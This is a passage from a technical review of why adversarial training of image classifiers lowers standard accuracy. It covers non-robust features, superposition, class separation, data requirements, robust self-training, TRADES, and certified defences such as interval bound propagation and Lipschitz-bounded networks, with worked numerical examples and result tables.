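On CIFAR-10, the new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. The visible content of the training images had no relation to their labels, so the network must have learned mostly from the perturbations. The perturbations may also have leaked a little information about visible content by slightly altering robust features, and a later analysis found that this leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy.

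A harder version of the experiment rules out leakage as the main explanation. Every image in a class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible content would have misclassified the test images, but accuracy was still 43.7%. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into broad ones such as dog and bird, accuracy was 87.9% in the original version and 64.4% in the harder one. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%, respectively, so the effect seems real, though its size varies.

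Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. They started from unrelated images and altered them until they produced the same activations in a robust network's last hidden layer as the original training images. Ordinary training on the altered images produced a partly robust network. When they used an ordinary network to guide the alterations instead, the network trained on the resulting images had almost no robustness. This suggests that vulnerability depends partly on the data, not on ordinary training alone.

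The removal of non-robust features was far from complete, however. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, a network trained on such "robust" images was 42.2% accurate under attack at 3/255 but only 2.0% accurate at 8/255. An adversarially trained network was 61.6% accurate at 8/255. Most successful attacks at 8/255 still seemed to use non-robust features, so the altered images had probably kept some of them.

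*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the account from everyday photographs to medical images, using the same definitions. It also compares saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction, for a robust and an ordinary network trained on images of organs. The robust network's map is more anatomically meaningful.

These experiments explain how adversarial training could reduce accuracy. An ordinary network uses every pattern that predicts the label, and adversarial training removes some of those patterns. The experiments don't show that the loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because the remaining robust features might be sufficient. Ilyas and colleagues describe distributions in which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, although adversarial training finds one that is both perfectly accurate and robust.

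### Explanations based on the network

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples could have other causes. If some come from flaws in a particular network, a training method could remove those examples without discarding any useful pattern in the data.

Crawford and colleagues tried to separate the two causes. They attacked one network and tested the resulting images on four others with the same design and training data but different random starting parameters. If the attack also changed the combined prediction of the four, they inferred that it had manipulated a pattern in the data that all the networks had learned. Otherwise they called it an adversarial bug, a weakness specific to one network.

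The share of successful attacks that are bugs depends heavily on the budget. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, it was between 23% and 64% at 1/255, depending on how little the combined prediction had to change for an attack to count as a bug. At the usual budget of 8/255, it was at most 0.2%, so nearly all successful attacks on this network seem to use patterns from the data. This inference assumes that networks with different starting parameters learn the same patterns, and Crawford and colleagues note that it may not hold for every architecture or dataset.

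Bugs also seem to be easier to fix without losing standard accuracy. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that favours parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly. It reduced the share of clear bugs at 1/255 from 23.1% to 0.5% and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. Crawford and colleagues cite earlier work in which the method gave some robustness to small attacks without lowering standard accuracy. It doesn't protect against larger attacks, and accuracy at 8/255 was only 0.6%.

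Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. A layer with 20 units can represent at most 20 features in perpendicular directions. It can represent more if the directions overlap, which works as long as few features are active at once. An attacker can exploit the overlaps by changing many features slightly. If one feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, raising each of those others by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5, to the network's reading of the first.

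Gorton and Lewis tested this in a small model that compressed 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. Making the features rarer increased superposition and generally made the model more vulnerable, while adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, an image network, they measured superposition indirectly and could test only how robustness affects it, so the direct evidence that superposition causes vulnerability comes from the small model.

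If Gorton and Lewis are right, accuracy falls for a different reason than in the artificial task. With less superposition, a network of a given size can represent fewer features, so it loses some useful ones. A larger network should then lose less accuracy. Gorton and Lewis also suggest that the perturbations in the mislabelled training sets carry combinations of useful features, which would explain why networks learn from those sets.

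In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism more precisely. Each input in their artificial task contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. This let them recompute the true label after every attack and count only attacks that left it unchanged. The network had to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes.

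Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps in that layer to calculate which perturbation should do the most damage. The perturbations found by PGD closely matched this prediction, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 means the same direction), while random perturbations scored about zero. As different networks arranged their features more similarly, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and that it complements explanations based on the data. This conclusion seems better supported than the claim that superposition is the main cause.

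Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead examined the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and altering it until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned the class at least 90% confidence. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied in only about ten by the same measure. A set that nearly fills the space of images passes close to every image, including those of other classes.

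Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, but even the most robust network's sets had a dimension far from that of real photographs. This correlation doesn't establish which property causes the other, or whether shrinking the sets must lower standard accuracy. The comparison with photographs probably also exaggerates the gap between networks and people, because a person can recognise a cat through a fair amount of random noise and the photographs contain few such images.

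### How far apart are the classes?

The main objection to an unavoidable trade-off in photographs is based on measured distances between images. The proof by Tsipras and colleagues requires the classes to overlap, so that an attacked input from one class can look exactly like an unaltered input from the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close images of different classes come to each other in four datasets, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They used ℓ∞ distance, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

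| Dataset | Twice the usual budget | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

In each dataset, images of different classes are more than twice the attacker's budget apart. Otherwise, an attacker could move two such images to the same point halfway between them, where no classifier could label both correctly. On CIFAR-10, the closest training images of different classes differ by about 54 out of 255 in at least one pixel value, and the attacker can change each value by at most 8. MNIST images would be far enough apart even with the budget of 0.3 that Tsipras and colleagues used for that dataset. These figures exclude a duplicate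 image with conflicting labels and one very noisy image in SVHN, and three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images in Restricted ImageNet.

Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust whenever classes are this far apart. Their classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class and predicts the closest class. An unaltered CIFAR-10 image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 54 steps from every other. An attack of 8 steps can change each distance by at most 8, so the prediction can't change, because the image's own class is within 8 steps and every other class is at least 46 away. They also built neural networks that were accurate and robust on some of the datasets, to show that networks can represent such classifiers.

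Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off isn't intrinsic to image classification and that current training methods cause it. Their theorem doesn't apply to the artificial task because its classes overlap. The strong feature is sometimes wrong and normal distributions are unbounded, so any combination of features can occur with either label. They also cite calculations that put the lowest robust error any classifier could achieve on standard datasets at zero for typical budgets.

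This is a good reason to doubt that the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues describes these datasets, but the measurements cover only the collected images. The wider populations that the datasets represent could contain much closer pairs of photographs from different classes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that such pairs must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. A condition that permits some overlap may be more realistic. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) works out such conditions for mixtures of normal distributions. It builds on a proof that, for equally common classes, a robust classifier can exist only if each class is localised, which roughly means that most of its examples fall within a small part of the input space.

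Separation in ℓ∞ distance is also an easy test to pass. The distance between two images is their largest difference in any single pixel value, and two unrelated photographs nearly always differ a lot somewhere among thousands of values. If someone gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the classes would probably still be well separated, apart from near-duplicates, although there would be nothing to learn. The measurements show that nearly identical images rarely have conflicting labels in these datasets, but not that the robust features of a new photograph are enough to identify its class. They also don't cover edited images outside the dataset, whose true label may change within a much smaller distance.

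Building the classifier in the proof also requires knowing every member of each class, including images that appear only at test time, but a learner has only the training set. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists but is much harder to find from the data than a linear classifier with 100% standard accuracy, which a learner can find easily. One feature always reveals the label, so that feature alone is enough for standard accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues made the related point in 2018 that, even if a perfect classifier exists for a benchmark, networks in practice may get part of their accuracy from non-robust features, and they will lose that part when adversarial training stops them from using those features.

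## Why does accuracy fall when an accurate and robust classifier exists?

In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training raised standard accuracy when there were few training images but lowered it when there were many. The benefit with few images was clearest on MNIST and weaker on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. The researchers compare adversarial training to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as mirrored ones, so that the network learns which changes don't matter. Such copies can help a lot when the network has few examples to learn from.

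With large training sets, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy even when the batches also included unaltered images. This is hard to explain if an accurate and robust classifier exists, because that classifier would give every attacked copy its training label, and correctly labeled examples ought to help. The most likely explanations are that robustness requires more data than standard accuracy does, and that training produces classifiers that interpolate poorly between examples.

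### How many examples robust learning needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study two equally common classes with d independent, normally distributed features. Each feature's mean is typically about 1 in magnitude, with a sign that depends on the class, and its standard deviation can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). They prove that one labelled example is enough for 99% standard accuracy, while 99% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations of size up to ε requires a number of examples roughly proportional to ε²√d.

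Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and each of 10,000 features has a mean equal to either the label or its negative, with a standard deviation of 5. The learner sees one labelled example, multiplies it by its label, and uses the resulting 10,000 numbers as weights. On new inputs, the weighted sum times the true label averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550. The classifier is right when this product is positive, which happens more than 99.9% of the time.

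But the weights are mostly noise, and their average size is about 4.07. An attacker who may change every feature by 0.25 can shift the sum by 0.25 × 4.07 × 10,000, or about 10,200. That cancels the whole lead, so accuracy under attack drops to about one half, no better than guessing.

Averaging several examples cancels much of the noise. With four, the weights have an average size of about 2.15, the attacker can remove only about 5,400 of the 10,000, and accuracy under attack is above 99.9%. The number of examples needed for robustness grows with the square root of d. With 100 million features and a standard deviation of 50, robustness would take more than a hundred examples, although one would still give high standard accuracy.

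With fewer than ε²√d / log d examples, up to a constant factor, every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy barely above one half. These examples are few and noisy, so the best estimate of each mean is close enough to zero that an attacker can subtract it from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other. Based on the training data, both classes then appear to have the same centre.

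Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap in image networks. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fitted the attacked training images completely, but got only 47% of the attacked test images right. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%, so its robustness carried over to new images much less well than its standard accuracy did. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, standard accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

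The need for extra data depends on the task. Schmidt and colleagues also consider features that are always +1 or −1 and agree with the class only slightly more often than not. An attacker who may change each feature by less than 1 can't reverse its sign, so a classifier that first rounds every feature back to +1 or −1 undoes the attack, and one example is again enough. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed to train a robust network. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, adds that robust models need many parameters.

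None of this by itself explains why training on attacked images makes a network less accurate on ordinary ones. The averaging classifier in the example does well on unaltered inputs whether it is trained on one example or four.

### How correct examples can make a model worse

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* how accuracy can fall even when it doesn't conflict with robustness. They analyse linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. The true values have no noise, so the true weights predict the value of every input perfectly, attacked or not.

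The learner has fewer examples than weights, so many sets of weights fit its data exactly. It chooses the set with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. Neural networks also usually have enough parameters to fit their training data in many ways.

One of the examples in the paper has three weights. Suppose their true values are 5, 1 and 2.

1. The only training point is (0, 0, 1), with the correct value 2. It fixes the third weight at 2 and gives no information about the others, so the minimum-norm fit sets them to zero: (0, 0, 2).
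2. A second point, (1, 1, 0), arrives with its correct value, 6. The first two weights must now add up to 6, and the smallest weights that do so are equal: (3, 3, 2).
3. The first weight has improved, because its error has fallen from 5 to 2. The second has got worse, because its error has risen from 1 to 2.

The effect on standard error, here the mean squared error on ordinary inputs, depends on how much each feature varies. Suppose the features are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the first has variance 1 and the second has variance 10.

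before the second point: 1 × 5² + 10 × 1² = 35

after the second point: 1 × 2² + 10 × 2² = 44

Adding the second point increased the error by a quarter, even though the point is correct. If both variances were 1, it would have reduced the error from 26 to 8. With these true weights, it increases the error only when the second feature's variance is more than seven times the first's.

Raghunathan and colleagues derive a general formula for the reduction in standard error:

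vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

Here v is the part of the true weights that the fit gains from the new data, w is the part still missing afterwards, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Only the second term can be negative. It measures the harm done in directions that the data still don't determine. In the example, v is (3, 3, 0) and w is (2, −2, 0), so the formula gives 99 − 108 = −9, which matches the rise from 35 to 44.

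A second example is closer to adversarial training because the added points are slightly shifted copies of the original ones, unlike the point added in the previous example. The true function is a staircase, and the learner fits a smooth curve through a few points on it. The ordinary fit is a straight line that follows the overall rise well. Adding the shifted copies, with correct values, forces the curve to lie flat around each original point, as the steps do. To do this while staying smooth, the curve swings far from the staircase where data are sparse.

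The harm to standard accuracy disappears once the data determine every weight. This is the main difference from the task of Tsipras and colleagues, in which accuracy falls however much data the learner has. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the difference in standard accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as they added labelled images.

That finding and the one by Tsipras and colleagues, who saw robust networks fall behind as data increased, can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Min and colleagues (2020) in which, for a weak attacker, the gap first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero. With a stronger attacker, whose perturbations can change the true answer, a gap remains even with unlimited data. The regression analysis doesn't prove that image networks lose accuracy for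 the same reason, but the shrinking gap is what we would expect if they did.

### Robust self-training

The analysis also suggests a remedy. If a model trained in the ordinary way predicts well on ordinary inputs, a robust model should stay close to its predictions wherever robustness doesn't require a change. Robust self-training, which other researchers had proposed to improve robustness, uses unlabelled images to keep the two models' predictions close.

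1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
2. Use its predictions as labels for a large set of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network on both sets, with a standard loss on the unaltered images and a robust loss on attacked ones.

In the regression example, every fit whose first two weights add up to 6 agrees with both points. The minimum-norm fit sets both weights to 3. The fit whose predictions stay closest to the original fit's on typical inputs sets them to about 5.45 and 0.55, because changing the second weight would alter the predictions much more than changing the first. Its standard error is about 2.3, compared with 35 for the original fit and 44 for the minimum-norm fit to both points.

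For noiseless linear regression, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that robust self-training never has a higher standard error than the ordinary fit it starts from, and that its robust error equals its standard error. The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled inputs and perturbations that leave the true value unchanged.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 comes from. All the networks in this table are WideResNet-28-10s, the perturbation budget is 8/255, and the attack is 20-step PGD.

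| Training | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The unlabelled images raised the robust network's standard accuracy by 4.5 points, to 91.8%, and its robust accuracy by almost 13 points. Compared with ordinary self-training on the same images, the robust network loses 4.6 points of standard accuracy, down from 7.9 without the extra images. Comparing it with the 95.2% in the first row would give a loss of only 3.4 points, but that ordinary network was trained without the extra images, which help ordinary networks too.

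Adding images did not by itself preserve standard accuracy. One method used the same unlabelled images only to make predictions consistent under attack, without a standard loss on them. Its standard accuracy was 83.2%, lower than that of adversarial training without extra images, although its robust accuracy rose to 56.5%. This supports the idea that the ordinary network's predictions help to preserve standard accuracy.

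For rotations and shifts, robust training did not lower standard accuracy. A smaller network reached 94.6% standard accuracy with ordinary training, 95.0% when trained on the worst of ten random transformations of each image, and 95.8% with robust self-training. Its robust accuracy was 0.2%, 73.9% and 75.1% respectively. Rotations and shifts are natural variations of a photograph, which probably explains why learning to ignore them also helps on unaltered images.

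### What TRADES balances

An image can count against robust accuracy for two reasons. The network may get it wrong without any attack, or it may get it right but lie so close to the decision boundary, where the prediction changes, that an attacker can push it across. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write this as a sum:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

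Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the network misclassifies. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie within the perturbation budget of its decision boundary. One CIFAR-10 network has a standard accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 56.61%, so its natural error is 15.08% and its boundary error is 28.31%.

Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each kind of error:

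min over θ of E [ L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image x, where f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. The second term compares the predictions on x and on the attacked image x′. The weight β sets how much a changed prediction counts relative to a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues write this weight as 1/λ, but later papers mostly use β.

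In the TRADES objective, the true label y appears only in the first term, so the network learns the label from the unaltered picture. The second term penalises changes in the prediction under attack, whether or not the prediction is correct, so it can also be used with unlabelled images. Under the objective of Mądry and colleagues, a network that mistakes a horse for a deer has to learn the label "horse" from an attacked picture.

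Zhang and colleagues illustrate a conflict between accuracy and robustness with a line divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but an attacker can push every input into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A constant classifier, which always gives the same answer, has 50% error on both measures. A very small weight β on robustness leads to the perfect classifier, and a very large one leads to the constant classifier. Because the attack changes the true label, this example can't explain a loss of accuracy where an accurate and robust classifier exists.

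Zhang and colleagues varied β on CIFAR-10 photographs and MNIST digits. Robust accuracy in this table is accuracy under PGD attack, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST.

| β | CIFAR-10 standard | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST standard | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 99.24% | 95.57% |
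| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers standard accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by about 18. Raising β from 1 to 5 lowers standard accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises robust accuracy by only 6. On MNIST, standard accuracy falls by a quarter of a point over the whole range. Even at a budget of 0.3, a larger MNIST network trained with TRADES reached 99.48% standard accuracy, close to an ordinary network's 99.50%, and kept 95.60% accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD.

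TRADES lets the user choose a balance between standard and robust accuracy, but it can also improve both. With β = 1, a WideResNet-34-10 had 88.64% standard and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the network by Mądry and colleagues. The older method therefore lost some accuracy unnecessarily. But the TRADES network's standard accuracy was still 6.7 points below the 95.29% of an ordinary WideResNet-34-10.

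TRADES also combines well with robust self-training. In the experiments by Raghunathan and colleagues, TRADES alone reached 84.0% standard and 55.4% robust accuracy, and adding the 500,000 unlabelled images raised these to 89.7% and 63.1%. The loss of standard accuracy, compared with ordinary networks trained on the same images, fell from 11.2 points to 6.7. That is a reduction of about two fifths, nearly the same proportion as with PGD.

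### Synthetic images, larger networks and mixtures

Generated images can provide far more training data than any collection of photographs. Wu and colleagues trained their small vision transformer mostly on such images, which raised both its standard accuracy and its accuracy under PGD by about 17 points. They didn't report results for a transformer trained on the same mixtures without attacks, so it is unclear how much of the gain made up for accuracy lost to adversarial training. Transformers tend to need a lot of data even without attacks, so some of the 17 points probably reflects low initial accuracy from too little data.

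The WideResNet-28-10 allows a better comparison. The RobustBench network of this design that was trained with extra synthetic images has 92.44% standard accuracy and 67.31% robust accuracy. Its standard accuracy is 2.8 points below that of Raghunathan and colleagues' ordinary network, compared with a gap of 7.9 points for adversarial training without extra images. The true loss may be somewhat larger, since the ordinary network was not trained on synthetic images.

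Larger networks usually help too. The ImageNet baselines in *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) include a ResNet-50 and a wider version of it, both adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255. The ResNet-50 has 64.02% standard and 34.96% robust accuracy, and the wider network has 68.46% and 38.14%. In the earlier ImageNet experiments, an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 75.84% standard accuracy and an ordinary wide ResNet 76.97%. If those are fair references, the extra width reduced the loss of standard accuracy from about 12 points to 8.5.

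The same effect is less regular on small photographs. After adversarial training, a WideResNet-32-10 had higher standard accuracy than a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (87.32% against 84.32%) but lower standard accuracy on CIFAR-100 (57.74% against 60.10%). Its robust accuracy was almost two points higher on both. A larger network can represent more features, but whether it keeps the ones that help on unaltered images seems to depend on how it is trained.

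MixedNUTS combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, so a single network doesn't have to be both accurate and robust. On CIFAR-100, it reaches 83.08% standard accuracy and almost 42% robust accuracy, while the most robust single model has 75% standard accuracy. Because the combination is itself a classifier, robust accuracy of almost 42% doesn't require standard accuracy as low as 75%. However, its standard accuracy is still 13 points below that of the best ordinary model.

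### Recent training methods

Generalist, a 2023 method that *Generalist++* extends, mixes the parameters of two copies of a network instead of their outputs. One copy trains on unaltered images and the other on attacked ones, while a third keeps a running average of their parameters. After the first 75 of 120 passes through the data, training regularly resets both copies to this average so that they don't drift too far apart to be combined. Only the averaged network makes predictions, so prediction takes no more computation than with an ordinary network.

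*Robust Alignment* (Wang et al., 2026) finds that images near the decision boundary need only weak perturbations, and bases a method called RAAT on this finding. RAAT also takes two augmented versions of each image, attacks both and blends the results. The network's prediction on this blend should match its predictions on the two unattacked versions, blended in the same proportions. The aim is to let the network respond gradually to a perturbation as long as its final label stays the same.

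The two papers use separately trained baselines, so it is fairest to compare each method with the adversarial training result from the same paper. All robust accuracies below are AutoAttack results at 8/255.

| Dataset and network | Method | Standard: before → after | Robust: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Generalist | 84.32% → 89.09% | 44.37% → 46.07% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | Generalist | 87.32% → 91.03% | 46.11% → 52.91% |
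| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Generalist | 60.10% → 62.97% | 23.87% → 23.96% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | RAAT | 82.92% → 83.69% | 46.74% → 47.94% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | RAAT | 87.49% → 87.54% | 50.96% → 51.76% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | RAAT | 56.56% → 58.53% | 25.02% → 25.65% |

Generalist recovers much more standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra images. Ordinary WideResNets slightly smaller and slightly larger than the one in the table reach 95.2% and 95.29%, so the drop in standard accuracy for this size shrinks from about 8 points to a little over 4. TRADES with β = 1 comes closer to Generalist than plain adversarial training does, but it reached only 87.20% standard and 49.81% robust accuracy on the same WideResNet.

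Some of this improvement may come from averaging parameters over time, which is already a common way to improve robust networks. In *Robust Alignment*, plain adversarial training with such averaging gave a network similar to the ResNet-18 83.50% standard accuracy and 49.89% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is almost four points higher than that of Generalist's ResNet-18, but its standard accuracy is more than five points lower. Generalist therefore seems to be a better method that also strikes a different balance between standard and robust accuracy.

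Generalist's gains were also smaller on ImageNet's larger photographs. It raised standard accuracy from 64.02% to 65.48% on the ResNet-50 and from 68.46% to 68.92% on the wider network, and robust accuracy rose by about one to one and a half points. More than ten points of the ResNet-50's loss in standard accuracy remained.

RAAT's gains in standard accuracy are modest. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, the increase of 0.05 points is smaller than the variation between training runs. On CIFAR-100, an older method that also encourages consistent predictions gave the same network a standard accuracy of 60.84%, about one point higher than RAAT, with almost the same robust accuracy. When Wang and colleagues combined RAAT with parameter averaging and other improvements, it reached 82.76% standard and 51.65% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The combination was more robust but slightly less accurate than parameter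 averaging alone, so its higher mean of the two scores comes entirely from robustness.

### How much of the loss is left

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, these comparisons suggest that around half of the usual loss of accuracy comes from limited data and avoidable weaknesses in training. Unlabelled images removed about two fifths of the loss in a matched comparison, synthetic images seem to remove more, and Generalist removed almost half without new data. We can't add these reductions together, because more data and better training may both correct the same mistakes. No experiment combined all three methods and compared the result with an ordinary network trained on the same images.

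The remaining loss of three to five points has no settled explanation. It could still be due to limited data, because the guarantee for robust self-training assumes an unlimited supply and 500,000 images is far from that. It could also come from useful non-robust features, which an ordinary network can use but a robust one must ignore. More data would remove the loss only in the first case.

Training ordinary and robust networks on the same increasingly large sets of images would help separate the two. Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling laws estimate how robustness improves with more data and compute, but a forecast of robust accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether the gap in standard accuracy would close. On ImageNet, most of the loss remains after every improvement described here, and the share that comes from limited data is unknown.

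## What does a certified defence guarantee, and what does it cost?

A certified defence establishes robustness by proof instead of by testing against a set of attacks. For each image, it computes a radius within which no perturbation can change the network's prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a radius at least as large as the budget.

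Finding the exact radius is usually impractical, so most methods use a lower bound that is easier to compute but often smaller than the true radius. A network may therefore be robust even when the method can't prove it, and training has to make the network robust in a way that the chosen method can verify. This extra requirement lowers standard accuracy further.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in the network with a range. It starts with the range of values the attacker can give each input, then computes the possible outputs layer by layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rules for each layer, and a network with two inputs is enough to show how they work.

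Suppose the inputs are x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.1. The network computes a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its score is a − b − 0.5, and it outputs "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Without an attack, the score is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the output is "cat".

1. The inputs lie in [0.5, 0.7] and [0.3, 0.5]. Their centres are 0.6 and 0.4, and each range extends 0.1 to either side.
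2. For a weighted sum, apply the weights to the centres and the absolute values of the weights to the half-widths. The sum x₁ + x₂ has centre 1.0 and half-width 0.2, so it lies in [0.8, 1.2]. The difference x₁ − x₂ has centre 0.2 and the same half-width, so it lies in [0, 0.4].
3. Apply ReLU to both ends of each range. Neither range contains negative numbers, so nothing changes.
4. The score has centre 0.3 and half-width 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so it lies in [−0.1, 0.7].

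This range includes negative scores, so the proof fails, even though no permitted attack can change the answer. Both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged here, so the score equals (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5, or 2x₂ − 0.5, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Interval propagation combines the lowest a with the highest b, but these cannot occur together, because the first requires x₁ = 0.5 and the second requires x₁ = 0.7. It can prove that the answer is constant only for budgets below 0.075, half the true limit of 0.15.

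Certified training computes the loss from the worst scores in these ranges. In the example, it would push the network to reduce its weights on x₁, even though x₁ has no effect on the score. The ranges widen in proportion to the budget and to the absolute weights in every layer, so a larger budget pushes the network harder to keep its weights small, whether or not those weights make it vulnerable. Small weights make it harder to fit the data.

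Most methods reduce this pressure by mixing the worst-case loss with another one. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compares several such mixtures. MTL-IBP adds the loss on attacked images, while SABR propagates a smaller box around an attacked image instead of the whole range the attacker can reach. SABR no longer gives a proof during training, so a slower, more exact verifier has to check the finished network.

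Kaulen and colleagues searched for the settings of each method at which neither standard nor certified accuracy could rise without the other falling. They often found settings that were better on both measures than the published ones, so part of the reported loss of accuracy came from poor tuning. SABR generally did best when standard accuracy had priority, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy did. The search also showed that recent methods had improved less than reported, especially at large budgets. Networks trained with interval bounds still generally do much worse than ordinary networks on unaltered images.

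### Lipschitz-bounded networks

The Lipschitz constant L of a network limits how quickly its scores can change. If two images are a distance d apart, their lists of scores differ by at most L × d, with both distances measured in the ℓ2 norm. This leads to a simple certificate:

certified radius = margin / (√2 · L)

The margin is the difference between the highest score and the second highest. The √2 appears because the smallest change that makes these two scores equal lowers the highest by half the margin and raises the second highest by the same amount, which gives the change an ℓ2 size of margin/√2.

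Suppose a network with L = 1 gives a picture a score of 1.0 for "horse" and 0.7 for "deer", the next-highest score. The margin is 0.3 and the certified radius is 0.3/1.414, or about 0.21. If the picture shows a horse, it counts towards certified accuracy at 36/255 (about 0.14) but not at 72/255 (about 0.28). Multiplying all the scores by ten would not change the radius, because L would grow tenfold too.

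A large margin does not prove that a network is robust if its Lipschitz constant, L, is large or unknown. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review of ten years of work on Lipschitz-bounded networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), gives an example from CIFAR-10. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on one image, but a perturbation of about 0.07 reduced it to zero. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

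The simplest way to bound L is to multiply the layers' constants, a rule that Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. For an ordinary network this bound can be far too high. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, although the network may never amplify a change by that much. Designers therefore usually give every layer a constant of 1, which makes the bound for the whole network 1 as well. They often do this with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve distances exactly.

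A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still be accurate, because dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes the constant 1 and leaves every prediction unchanged. The difficulty comes from training. The usual loss rewards large differences between scores, and a network with a low constant can't give very different scores to images that are close together. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a network smooths over sharp transitions between classes and spreads its probabilities too evenly.

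They trained networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, changing only the constant. The first two accuracy columns below show standard accuracy and certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. The last column shows accuracy under AutoAttack at the larger ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

| Lipschitz constant | Standard | Certified, 36/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.14% | 55.89% | 47.45% |
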